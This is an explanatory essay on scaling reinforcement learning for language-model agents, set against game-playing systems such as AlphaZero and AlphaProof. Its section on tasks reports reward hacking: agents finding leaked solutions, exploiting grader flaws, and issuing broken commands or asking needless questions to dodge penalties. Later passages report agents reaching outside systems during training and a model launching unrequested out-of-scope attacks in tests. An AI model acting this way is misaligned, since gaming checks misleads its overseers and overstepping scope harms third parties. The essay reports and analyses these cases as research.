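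Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on maths problems in a similar way. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i receives a score rᵢ, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Unlike OpenAI Five's training, this method doesn't need a running estimate of the return, but it gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, so it also discourages the useful steps in failed attempts.

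As in the Dota system, one group of GPUs, the generators, writes the attempts and another, the trainers, updates the model.

Pre-training gives language-model agents a starting point for reinforcement learning, as human replays did for AlphaStar. A pre-trained model solves many tasks before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a network with random parameters would practically never write a program that passes its tests, however many copies ran.

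A language model working alone, though, has no opponent to keep the difficulty suitable. A fixed task doesn't get harder as the model improves, and if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Someone therefore has to supply tasks of the right difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of containing at least one success if the pass rate is 2%, but only about a 6% chance if it is 0.1%. At the other extreme, Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem their model had solved in 90% or more of its attempts.

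### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Formal mathematics comes closest to a game. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and it checks whether each step is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to write these proofs by combining a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes the environment for a small prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. The state is the list of goals that remain to be proved. An action is a tactic, a command that settles a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The program discards invalid tactics at once and can return to any earlier state to try another tactic.

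Some tactics split a proof into parts. A proof by induction, for instance, needs one argument for the first case and another for the step from each case to the next. The search can work on these separately, but it has to finish both. When every branch is complete, the reward is

r = −d,

where d is the depth of the finished proof, counted along its longest branch. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more steps in a row, the depth is six. The reward therefore favours short proofs and proofs that divide the work.

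As in AlphaZero, the network both suggests moves and evaluates the current position. Here it evaluates a position by estimating the number of steps still needed on the longest branch, which it can learn to do from finished proofs. Proof search has exact rules, and its results can be judged without a human.

AlphaZero needed only the starting position and an opponent to generate games, but a Lean prover needs a supply of statements to prove. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Each problem was translated in many different ways, which produced 80 million formal statements, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof's network had 3 billion parameters.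 Before reinforcement learning, it trained on 300 billion tokens of text and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs.

Kripner and Straka put AlphaProof's reinforcement learning at 80,000 TPU-days, or about 220 TPU-years. That is somewhat more chip time than AlphaZero's longer Go run used for self-play, and AlphaProof's chips were newer. Translating the problems into 80 million formal statements took another 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning itself and nearly two minutes of chip time per statement.

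AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a mistranslated problem was still useful for practice even if the mistranslation made it false.

In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The programs solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

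AlphaProof kept training during the contest, generating variations of each problem and learning from the ones it could prove or disprove until it found a full solution. According to Kripner and Straka, this stage took about 500 TPU-days per problem. It is possible only because Lean can check the result for any variation, even one no mathematician has seen.

Later provers have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students, and another that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Many recent systems rely on large general-purpose language models, and some do not use AlphaProof's kind of search.

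*Formal Conjectures* (2026) compares the two approaches on 100 formal statements. AlphaProof solved 43% with 1,000 search steps and 49% with 16,000, while the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, which has the language model sketch a proof and leaves the smaller gaps to a specialist prover, solved 66%. Combining the approaches added 17 points to AlphaProof's better score, more than AlphaProof gained from 16 times as much search.

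### Hundreds of thousands of sandboxes

Coding agents cannot use a fast simulator like the ones for Generals.io, because their environment includes compilers, test suites and operating systems. Developers run many ordinary sandboxes instead.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, wrote in a post that training its Composer model required "hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandboxed coding environments in the cloud". OpenAI Five trained on about as many concurrent games. Cursor adapted the machines that already ran its customers' agents and rewrote the software that assigns them, because training needs many sandboxes in sudden bursts. In another passage of the post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Cursor wrote that the training could run across thousands of Nvidia GPUs.

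When an agent trains in the machines that customers use, there is little room for its training to differ from its work. The two differ more when the agent has to practise on another company's product. Companies build replicas of shopping sites, spreadsheets and office software for this purpose, but one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many of them are too buggy to be useful.

Cursor is unusual in publishing its number, since most developers don't disclose the scale of their training. More is known about total computation. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to teach its R1-Zero model to reason, or 3.75% of the computation it used for pre-training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for its predecessor, o1. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart that suggested its Grok 4 model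 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

This computation produces very little experience by the standards of games. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, one attempt costs $7.50 and one task $480. If a developer uses the task in five training runs, its lifetime cost is $2,400.

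Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in making the computation look expensive next to its product. A developer that runs its own model on its own chips would also pay less than customers are charged. But even at a tenth of the price, an attempt would cost far more than a game. Ataraxos played its 163 million games of Stratego for under $8,000. At Mechanize's price, the same money would pay for about 1,070 attempts.

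Running the language model takes most of this time. AlphaZero's network needed about 50 microseconds per position. A large language model does much more arithmetic for every token, and it has to generate tokens in order because each depends on those before it. At 50 tokens a second, 500,000 tokens take almost three hours, not counting the time the agent spends waiting for programs to run.

### Eight hours for one score

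Suppose an attempt takes eight hours and the grader scores it only at the end. If the trainers wait for a full set of attempts before each update, they can make three updates a day, or 21 a week. More sandboxes would make each update more reliable, up to the critical batch size, but wouldn't increase the number of updates. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 7,400 updates, which would take nearly seven years at 21 a week.

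OpenAI could train on 34-second pieces of two-hour Dota games because rewards arrived throughout each game and the network's estimate V accounted for the rewards expected after each piece ended. A piece from the third hour of a coding task usually contains no reward. To train on it, the developer would need an estimate of whether the half-finished program will eventually pass its tests, and an error in that estimate would reinforce the wrong actions.

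A single pass-or-fail result also gives little information about a long attempt. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, one result provides about 0.14 bits of information on average, spread over as many as half a million tokens. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper from late 2025, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives language models less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training, which corrects the model on every token of text.

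The problem is smaller when a checker can judge each step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method for training provers in which Lean scores individual tactics as well as the complete proof. The method deducts 0.1 points for an erroneous tactic and 0.05 for a partly valid one. Ordinary software development has no equivalent of Lean to confirm that an agent is on the right track after three hours, although a grader can award partial credit for tests that already pass.

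The usual remedy for the waiting is asynchronous training. The sandboxes start their attempts at different times, so some finish every few minutes and the trainers can update the model frequently even if each attempt takes hours. The drawback is staleness, which grows with the length of the attempt because the model keeps being updated while the attempt runs.

Khatri and colleagues compared two versions of this method. In the older one, the generators write a whole batch of attempts with one version of the model, and the trainers make several updates from it. In the newer one, PipelineRL, the generators run continuously. After each update they receive the new parameters and continue their unfinished attempts, so the end of an attempt may come from a newer model than its beginning. To correct for this, the trainers weight each token by ρ, the ratio of new to old probability used in PPO, capped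 so that a few tokens can't dominate the update. Both versions reached about the same level of skill, but PipelineRL used much less computation because fewer machines stood idle.

The trainers also had to wait whenever they got too far ahead of the generators, and a limit of eight updates worked best. That limit is small compared with Dota, where each published version of the policy was 32 updates newer than the last.

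The attempts in these experiments were short, with at most about 14,000 tokens of output. If the same limit applied to the oldest tokens of an eight-hour attempt, the trainers could make one update an hour, or 168 a week. That is eight times as many as they could make by waiting for complete sets, but the 7,400 updates would still take ten months. This estimate is rough because Khatri and colleagues left multi-step agents to future research, and longer tasks may tolerate older data.

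Developers can also save time by keeping the attempts short, though the model ends up somewhat less skilled. Khatri and colleagues stopped the model when it reached its token limit and made it answer with what it had. Raising the total limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a better model in the end.

Cursor has found another source of quick scores in its customers. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the company turns users' reactions to its agent into rewards and releases a retrained model every five hours. With one such model, users kept 2.3% more of the agent's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A reaction to one edit comes much sooner than the result of a day's work, but Cursor can collect this experience only as fast as people use the product.

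### What ten thousand times more computation buys

More computation improves a model by a diminishing amount. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how, and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R the pass rate after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 2, close to the value for the best recipe in one comparison, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which more practice of the same kind adds almost nothing.

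Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with a model of 8 billion parameters, then continued the run to 100,000. The results stayed close to the curve's predictions.

The ceiling A depends on how the developer trains. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 52% to 61%, because the generators and trainers had been getting slightly different probabilities for the same token. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised it. A larger model exceeded the smaller one's final score using a sixth of the computation.

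These curves hold for one model and one set of training data. Training went through about 52,000 problems repeatedly, so longer runs repeated the same problems more often. A larger supply of good tasks might raise the performance ceiling.

Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to see how much more computation has improved the largest commercial models. Both charts show o1's scores on the AIME, a US school mathematics contest. When OpenAI let the finished model write about 100 times as much before answering, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning raised the score about half as much for the same increase in computation, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the computation.

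A training curve for o3 fits this estimate, and so do comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 at different answer lengths. To extend it, Ord used older estimates that 100 times more pre-training, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, improves a model as much as 1,000 times more thinking. The first two columns of figures below give his estimated equivalences. The last column shows the result if each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning gave twice as much improvement.

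| Gain | More thinking per answer | More reinforcement learning (Ord) | The same, with twice the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 3× | 10× | 3× |
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | 100× | 10,000× | 100× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |

The early increases added little to total training computation because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If it used 1% as much computation as pre-training, a tenfold increase raised the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, as they seem to have been for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that one or two more such increases might be feasible, but that the gains available for little extra computation were nearly over.

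Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that letting a model think for longer is often the more efficient choice, but disputes how much can be concluded from the 10,000-fold figure. It argues that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from the charts, that the charts have only a few points from which to estimate a slope, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise on this part of training when it made o1. It also notes that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues has more than twice the slope of a common older method, though at a much smaller scale.

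The slope is an exponent, so doubling it turns a factor of a million into a factor of a thousand, as the last column of the table shows. Public data aren't enough to determine the slope for today's largest models. Ord's case is strongest where he relies least on the slope, in his arithmetic for a budget where reinforcement learning is no longer a small item.

Epoch AI also doubts that the extra thinking will stay expensive. In April 2025, one model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. In December, another needed 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that small models trained to copy larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

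### Writing the tasks, and cheating on them

Once a game exists, it provides a free training environment, but environments and tasks for language-model agents are a separate expense. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a product such as Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

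The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, whereas AlphaProof got 80 million statements by automatic translation. The sum is still small compared with spending on computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

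The interviewees worried more about quality than price. Their main concern was reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the project that the builder forgot to remove.

Parallel practice makes agents more likely to find flaws in the grader. If a flaw lets one attempt in 10,000 through, a single agent would rarely come across it, but 200,000 attempts would hit it about 20 times. On a task that no attempt solves honestly, one cheat among 64 attempts gets an advantage of +0.98 and each honest failure gets −0.02, so the update strengthens the cheat and hardly anything else. To the developer, the pass rate of 1 in 64 makes the task look like an ideal hard one. One way to tell the difference is to pay another expert to solve the task without seeing the answer.

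The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that the training also encourages the habits behind the cheating. Persistence, trying unlikely ideas and working out how a task will be judged help with honest tasks, but they also help an agent find flaws in graders. Training on live use doesn't prevent this. According to the daily.dev summary, Cursor's agent learned to issue broken commands, which let it avoid a negative reward, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

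Formal proof is safer, though it doesn't remove the problem. Kripner and Straka found that the program connecting their prover to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every finished proof separately. A correct proof may also prove the wrong statement. An audit of the 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that did not match the original mathematics. Seven of the mismatches were harmless, four statements could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim, so a prover could get credit for proving less than intended.

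Tighter sandboxes close some of these holes, but agents need to practise with live tools, and often the internet, to become useful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training after agents reached other organisations' systems. The number of agents a developer can run with live tools therefore also depends on how well it can contain them.

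## Does a learner's inefficiency stop mattering once experience is cheap?

People draw opposite lessons about AI risk from programs that need centuries of practice to play one game well.

### The sceptic's argument

The sceptical case draws on several writers, none of whom defends all of it. It runs as follows:

1. Current systems need far more practice than people do to reach the same skill.
2. A skill that comes from enormous practice, or from knowledge that the builders put in, is weak evidence of an ability to cope with new situations.
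3. The work that would make AI transformative or dangerous consists largely of new situations, for which little practice exists.
4. Simulation can't supply the missing practice, because nobody can write an accurate simulator or an automatic score for most of that work.
5. Cheaper experience will therefore not carry these systems to such work. Somebody first has to find a method that learns more as people do.

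The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, which had practised for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the people.

Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to what people bring to the game. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they treat other people as having goals. A child who watches an expert play can work out what the on-screen character is trying to do, and from that which objects are good or bad. But Lake and colleagues don't claim that a machine has to learn this way, and they write that their article has little bearing on AI that isn't meant to imitate people.

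The second premise comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The definition allows for what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks lay from that experience. In simplified form, a system that has learned a task scores

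generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet divides a program's skill by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, because a builder with unlimited amounts of either can produce high skill at any number of tasks with hardly any power to generalise. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at the same task, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 9,990, the first scores 500 times as high.

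Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. For questions of risk, the definition matters less than the prediction that goes with it, that an inefficient learner will fail at tasks it has not practised. A program that needs 45,000 years of practice to beat the world champion scores low under Chollet's formula, but it is no worse at the game for that, and the score matters only if the prediction holds.

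In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) predicts such failures for AlphaZero and the Go programs before it. He treats an agent's abilities as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied the rules, the tree search and network layers that recognise a pattern anywhere on the board, although DeepMind had described the program as starting from a blank slate, which would put the three innate factors close to zero.

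Marcus also points out that the result was narrow. A person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, or say where to move in order to lose territory on purpose. AlphaZero could do neither without new training. DeepMind later addressed part of his criticism with MuZero, which learned its own model of how each game works and still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind again built in the tree search, and MuZero was still narrow because it also trained afresh for each game.

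Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues for the third and fourth premises. He thinks that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most valuable work no record exists of people doing it. There is plenty of writing about negotiation, for example, but there are few full records of negotiations and their outcomes. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

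On this view, better sample efficiency wouldn't help much, because a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still learns nothing when there is none. Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because a simulator of a market would need data on how buyers will react to a new product, and that data doesn't exist until they have reacted. Automatic scores are also unreliable. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that an automatic grader accepted.

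Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts much of this picture but is more alarmed by it. He points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them can take up industrial design or open a restaurant and figure it out. Developers who wanted an AI to run a restaurant would start a research project, collecting files from thousands of restaurants or building a simulated one. Byrnes infers from the brain's abilities that a much better learning algorithm exists, and guesses that a machine using it could train to human level on a single gaming GPU. If he is right, AI could improve suddenly because today's systems are so inefficient, and the fifth step of the argument is not reassuring.

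### What cheap experience buys

One reason a learner's inefficiency may matter less is that a trained policy can be copied. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A hundred million learners therefore spend two billion hours, or about 228,000 years, practising, because none of them can copy another's skill. Gigaflow's 9,500 years of simulated driving produced one policy that any number of cars could run. Gigaflow has not driven a real car, so this compares only practice time, but the same calculation applies to any skill that still works outside the simulator.

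Training costs have also fallen, only partly because simulation is cheaper. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, saved more by learning from fewer games than by making each game cheaper, so sample efficiency still mattered even where experience was plentiful.

Sample efficiency has improved quickly. Dorner compared published training curves for Atari programs and found that the play needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months. Yet the most ambitious projects increased their play from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. The best scores rose about twice as fast without a limit on play as with a limit of 200 million frames. Dorner thinks this suggests that roughly half the progress came from more play and the rest from better methods and more computation.

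*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how far computation can replace samples. Its program, EfficientZero, played each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps, or just under two hours. It averaged about 190% of the score of human testers who had practised for about as long, and its median score was also above theirs. DQN needed about 500 times as much play to reach similar scores.

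EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, learns a model that predicts what will follow each action, then searches ahead inside that model before it moves. MuZero trained its model only on signals of success, such as rewards, which are scarce in two hours of play. EfficientZero adds a comparison between the model's prediction of the next situation and the one that actually appeared, which gives it a correction at every step. It also searches old play again with the latest network to get better training targets from the same samples.

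With all this searching and replaying, EfficientZero took about seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours, to train on two hours of play. For each hour of play, it used about 60 times as much GPU time as DQN had, on chips several years newer. It still used only about an eighth as much GPU time in total, because it trained on far less play.

A 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, raised the average to 243% with the same two hours. But a few very large wins pulled that average up, and the program beat the human testers on only 15 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where rewards come late and depend on long searches, it scored 100 against nearly 70,000 for the testers. The testers also outscored it on Frostbite, the example that Lake and colleagues chose. The benchmark leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game best known for rewards that are hard to find.

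Byrnes objects to the way such results count practice. He supposes that AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played its other 40 million or so within its own model of the game. That would be interesting, he says, but anyone who wanted to understand AlphaZero would still need to know about the 40 million. His objection is fair if the aim is to compare the program's learning with a person's. But a company with a slow robot or a small set of expensive tasks has a different aim, and the distinction between real and imagined practice is what matters to it. Imagined practice is still only as good as the model, which learns from the same few hours of play.

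### Twenty hours of driving or sixteen years

The sceptic's first premise compares a program with random parameters to a person who has already lived for years. In 2026, people argued online about how much of the gap in the experience each needs to learn this explains. Those who think it explains most of the gap say a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours because they have already spent about two decades seeing, moving and dealing with other people.

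*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a simple platform game. The researchers drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different and turned the game on its side. Each change slowed people down. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects at once, the time people needed rose from under two minutes to over 20, and their exploration became almost random. A reinforcement learning program that explored out of curiosity did about as well after most of these changes, because it had never used the cues.

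So a large part of people's speed at video games comes from earlier experience and inborn expectations, and does not carry over to games that violate them. The experiment can't show how much is inborn and how much people learn in childhood. The players also weren't complete beginners, since they still knew how to move a figure around a screen.

Byrnes accepts that the usual comparison is unfair but says that a fair one would lead to the same conclusion. He argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then let it drive for 30 hours and get a competent driver. If that were possible, it would be far easier than what the driverless-car companies have been doing.

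A defender of current methods replied that the obstacle may be the size of the network. Tesla's fourth-generation in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the brain has perhaps 150 trillion connections. If one connection is equivalent to one parameter, a crude assumption, a network that fills the car's memory is nearly 5,000 times smaller than the brain. The defender gave about a 60% chance that a far larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. Neither side has run this experiment, so the driving example is weak evidence for either position.

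The Dwarkesh Podcast essay deals with the argument from size more precisely, for language models. It uses the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, in which a model's error in predicting the next word is

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

The predicted loss is E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. When a developer splits computation optimally between N and D, the second term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the third. An infinitely large model would make the second term vanish, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

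The essay estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a leading model trains on 10 trillion or more, at least 50,000 times as many. By the essay's formula, making the model infinitely large would narrow that gap by less than a factor of ten. The argument's weakness is that the formula measures next-word prediction, at which language models are already better than people, so it doesn't directly show how much data a larger model would need to learn a subject such as accountancy.

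Children take in far more data through their senses than through language, but that can't explain the gap in efficiency. Counting everything they see and hear raises the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, by the essay's estimate, yet people born blind or deaf grow up with normal general intelligence.

The other explanation is that children choose what to learn next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that exploring optimally could in theory reduce the data a learner needs by enough to explain the entire gap, but that what children actually choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

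Evolution may have supplied the rest, but it can't have stored much detailed knowledge. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest language models take up terabytes. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests that evolution instead found good learning rules and good goals for learning. Its stronger point is that an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, while a pre-trained model may need worked examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill.

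Prior learning therefore weakens the first premise without refuting it. It explains much of the difference between a person and a network that starts from random parameters, but less of the difference between an educated person and a language model trained on most of the internet.

### Slow to train, quick to adapt

Parallel simulation hides *training inefficiency*, the amount of practice a learner needs before anyone uses it. The premise about new situations concerns *adaptation*, which is how quickly the finished system copes with something it did not practise, measured by the steps it takes or the mistakes it makes on the job. One training run can serve every copy and every user, but each copy that meets a new situation has to adapt on the spot, in real time.

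AlphaZero could not adapt to new situations, because each of its networks learned a single game. The chess network, for example, could not have learned shogi in an afternoon. If training always worked this way, abundant experience would produce only specialized networks, and the second premise would hold.

A builder can, however, make quick adaptation the skill that the learner practises. OpenAI's robot hand did this on a small scale when the policy learned to work out the properties of whatever cube it was holding. The general method goes by the name of meta-reinforcement learning. The simulator gives the learner a task with hidden rules and several attempts in a row at it. The policy's parameters stay fixed during these attempts, but its memory carries over from one to the next. Training raises the total reward over all the attempts:

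R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k.

Suppose one of four levers opens a door, and the right lever changes with every task. The agent gets ten attempts per task. An agent without a memory can only guess, so it opens the door 2.5 times on average. An agent that tries the levers in turn and then sticks with the right one opens it 8.5 times on average. Because the agent can't score well by memorising one lever, training can raise its score only by making it better at learning which lever works.

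DeepMind applied this on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its Adaptive Agent trained in a simulated 3D world that could generate a huge variety of tasks, with different layouts, goals and rules about what happens when two objects touch. The agent's policy was a large network with a long memory, and an automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. On new, hand-designed tasks, the agent worked out the hidden rules by trying things, then used them. It improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as human players.

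This is direct evidence that inefficient training can produce quick adaptation. The agent needed an immense amount of simulated practice before it could learn new tasks with very little. However, the new tasks came from the same simulator, with the same kinds of objects and the same physics. The experiment shows adaptation within a family of tasks that the builders had designed, and adapting to a changed lever in a simulated room is very different from learning a new profession.

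Language models adapt in a similar way, though at first nobody set out to train them to do it. A model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool correctly in the same session. Its parameters don't change, so it loses what it learned when the session ends unless something saves it. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay's complaint about hundreds of experts per skill is about training, so it can apply to a model that also adapts this way.

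### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has been the hardest public test of adaptation in language models. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Each environment is a small game on a coloured grid with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels build on earlier ones. People can solve all the environments.

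The benchmark measures how many actions a system needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition. For each level that the system completes, it receives roughly

(actions in the human baseline / actions the system took)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Only moves in the game count, so a model may think for as long as it likes between them. Like EfficientZero, it can spend computation to save samples.

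The revised version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, as the best score by a leading language model at release. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for Opus 5. On September 3, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on ARC Prize's Standard harness. If Astra finished every level and exceeded the human baseline by the same proportion each time, that score would mean it took about 26% more actions than the baseline. The same score could also come from many near-perfect levels and a good number of failures.

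A harness is the software around a model that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the past it can still see. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it works the same way for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use features its developer designed to manage its working record.

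The two results come from the same model, so a difference in training can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is memory. A long game produces a long record, and a system that loses track of what it has tried will repeat experiments and waste actions. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, but 99.9% is more relevant for predicting what a system built on Astra can do, because anyone who deploys the model can also choose the harness.

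Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. This counts against the second premise if it means that systems built by mass practice can't learn anything new on the spot. ARC Prize doesn't publish the environments used for these scores, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the details of their training, so it's unclear how they achieved the gain. Their models may have practised on thousands of similar puzzle games, as the Adaptive Agent did, or the gain may have come from more general improvements. In the first case, abundant practice would have taught the models to adapt, but perhaps only to small games on grids. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

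Every ARC-AGI-3 environment also has the properties that make a game easy to practise, since a program can restart it, run copies of it and report the result. The benchmark therefore can't test the fourth premise, which is about work that lacks these properties.

### Which dangerous skills resemble a game?

The skills that matter most for AI risk share, to varying degrees, the properties that made games so easy to practise. The sources below give the clearest recent evidence on four of these skills.

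OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its Critical level of cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

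In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, its system can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

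Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with laboratory biology, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

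| Skill | Copies, resets and speed | Automatic score | Match between practice and reality | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into computers | Good: sandboxes are cheap to copy and reset | Usually, since an attempt either gains access or fails | Close for software, weaker for defenders who react | Astra at OpenAI's Critical level; unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs |
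| Software research | Good for code, slow for experiments that need long training runs | Partly: a program can time code or check a test score, but not judge whether a question was worth asking | Identical for engineering, partial for choosing and judging ideas | Agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results |
| Persuasion | Poor with people, good with simulated listeners | Rarely, because lasting changes of mind show up late | Uncertain, since simulated listeners may not react as people do | AI beat debate champions and professional canvassers |
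| Laboratory biology | Poor: living material sets the pace, and failures use up supplies | Partly, through instruments | Weak, because simulators cover only fragments of the process | Significant help for well-resourced groups, by Anthropic's own assessment |

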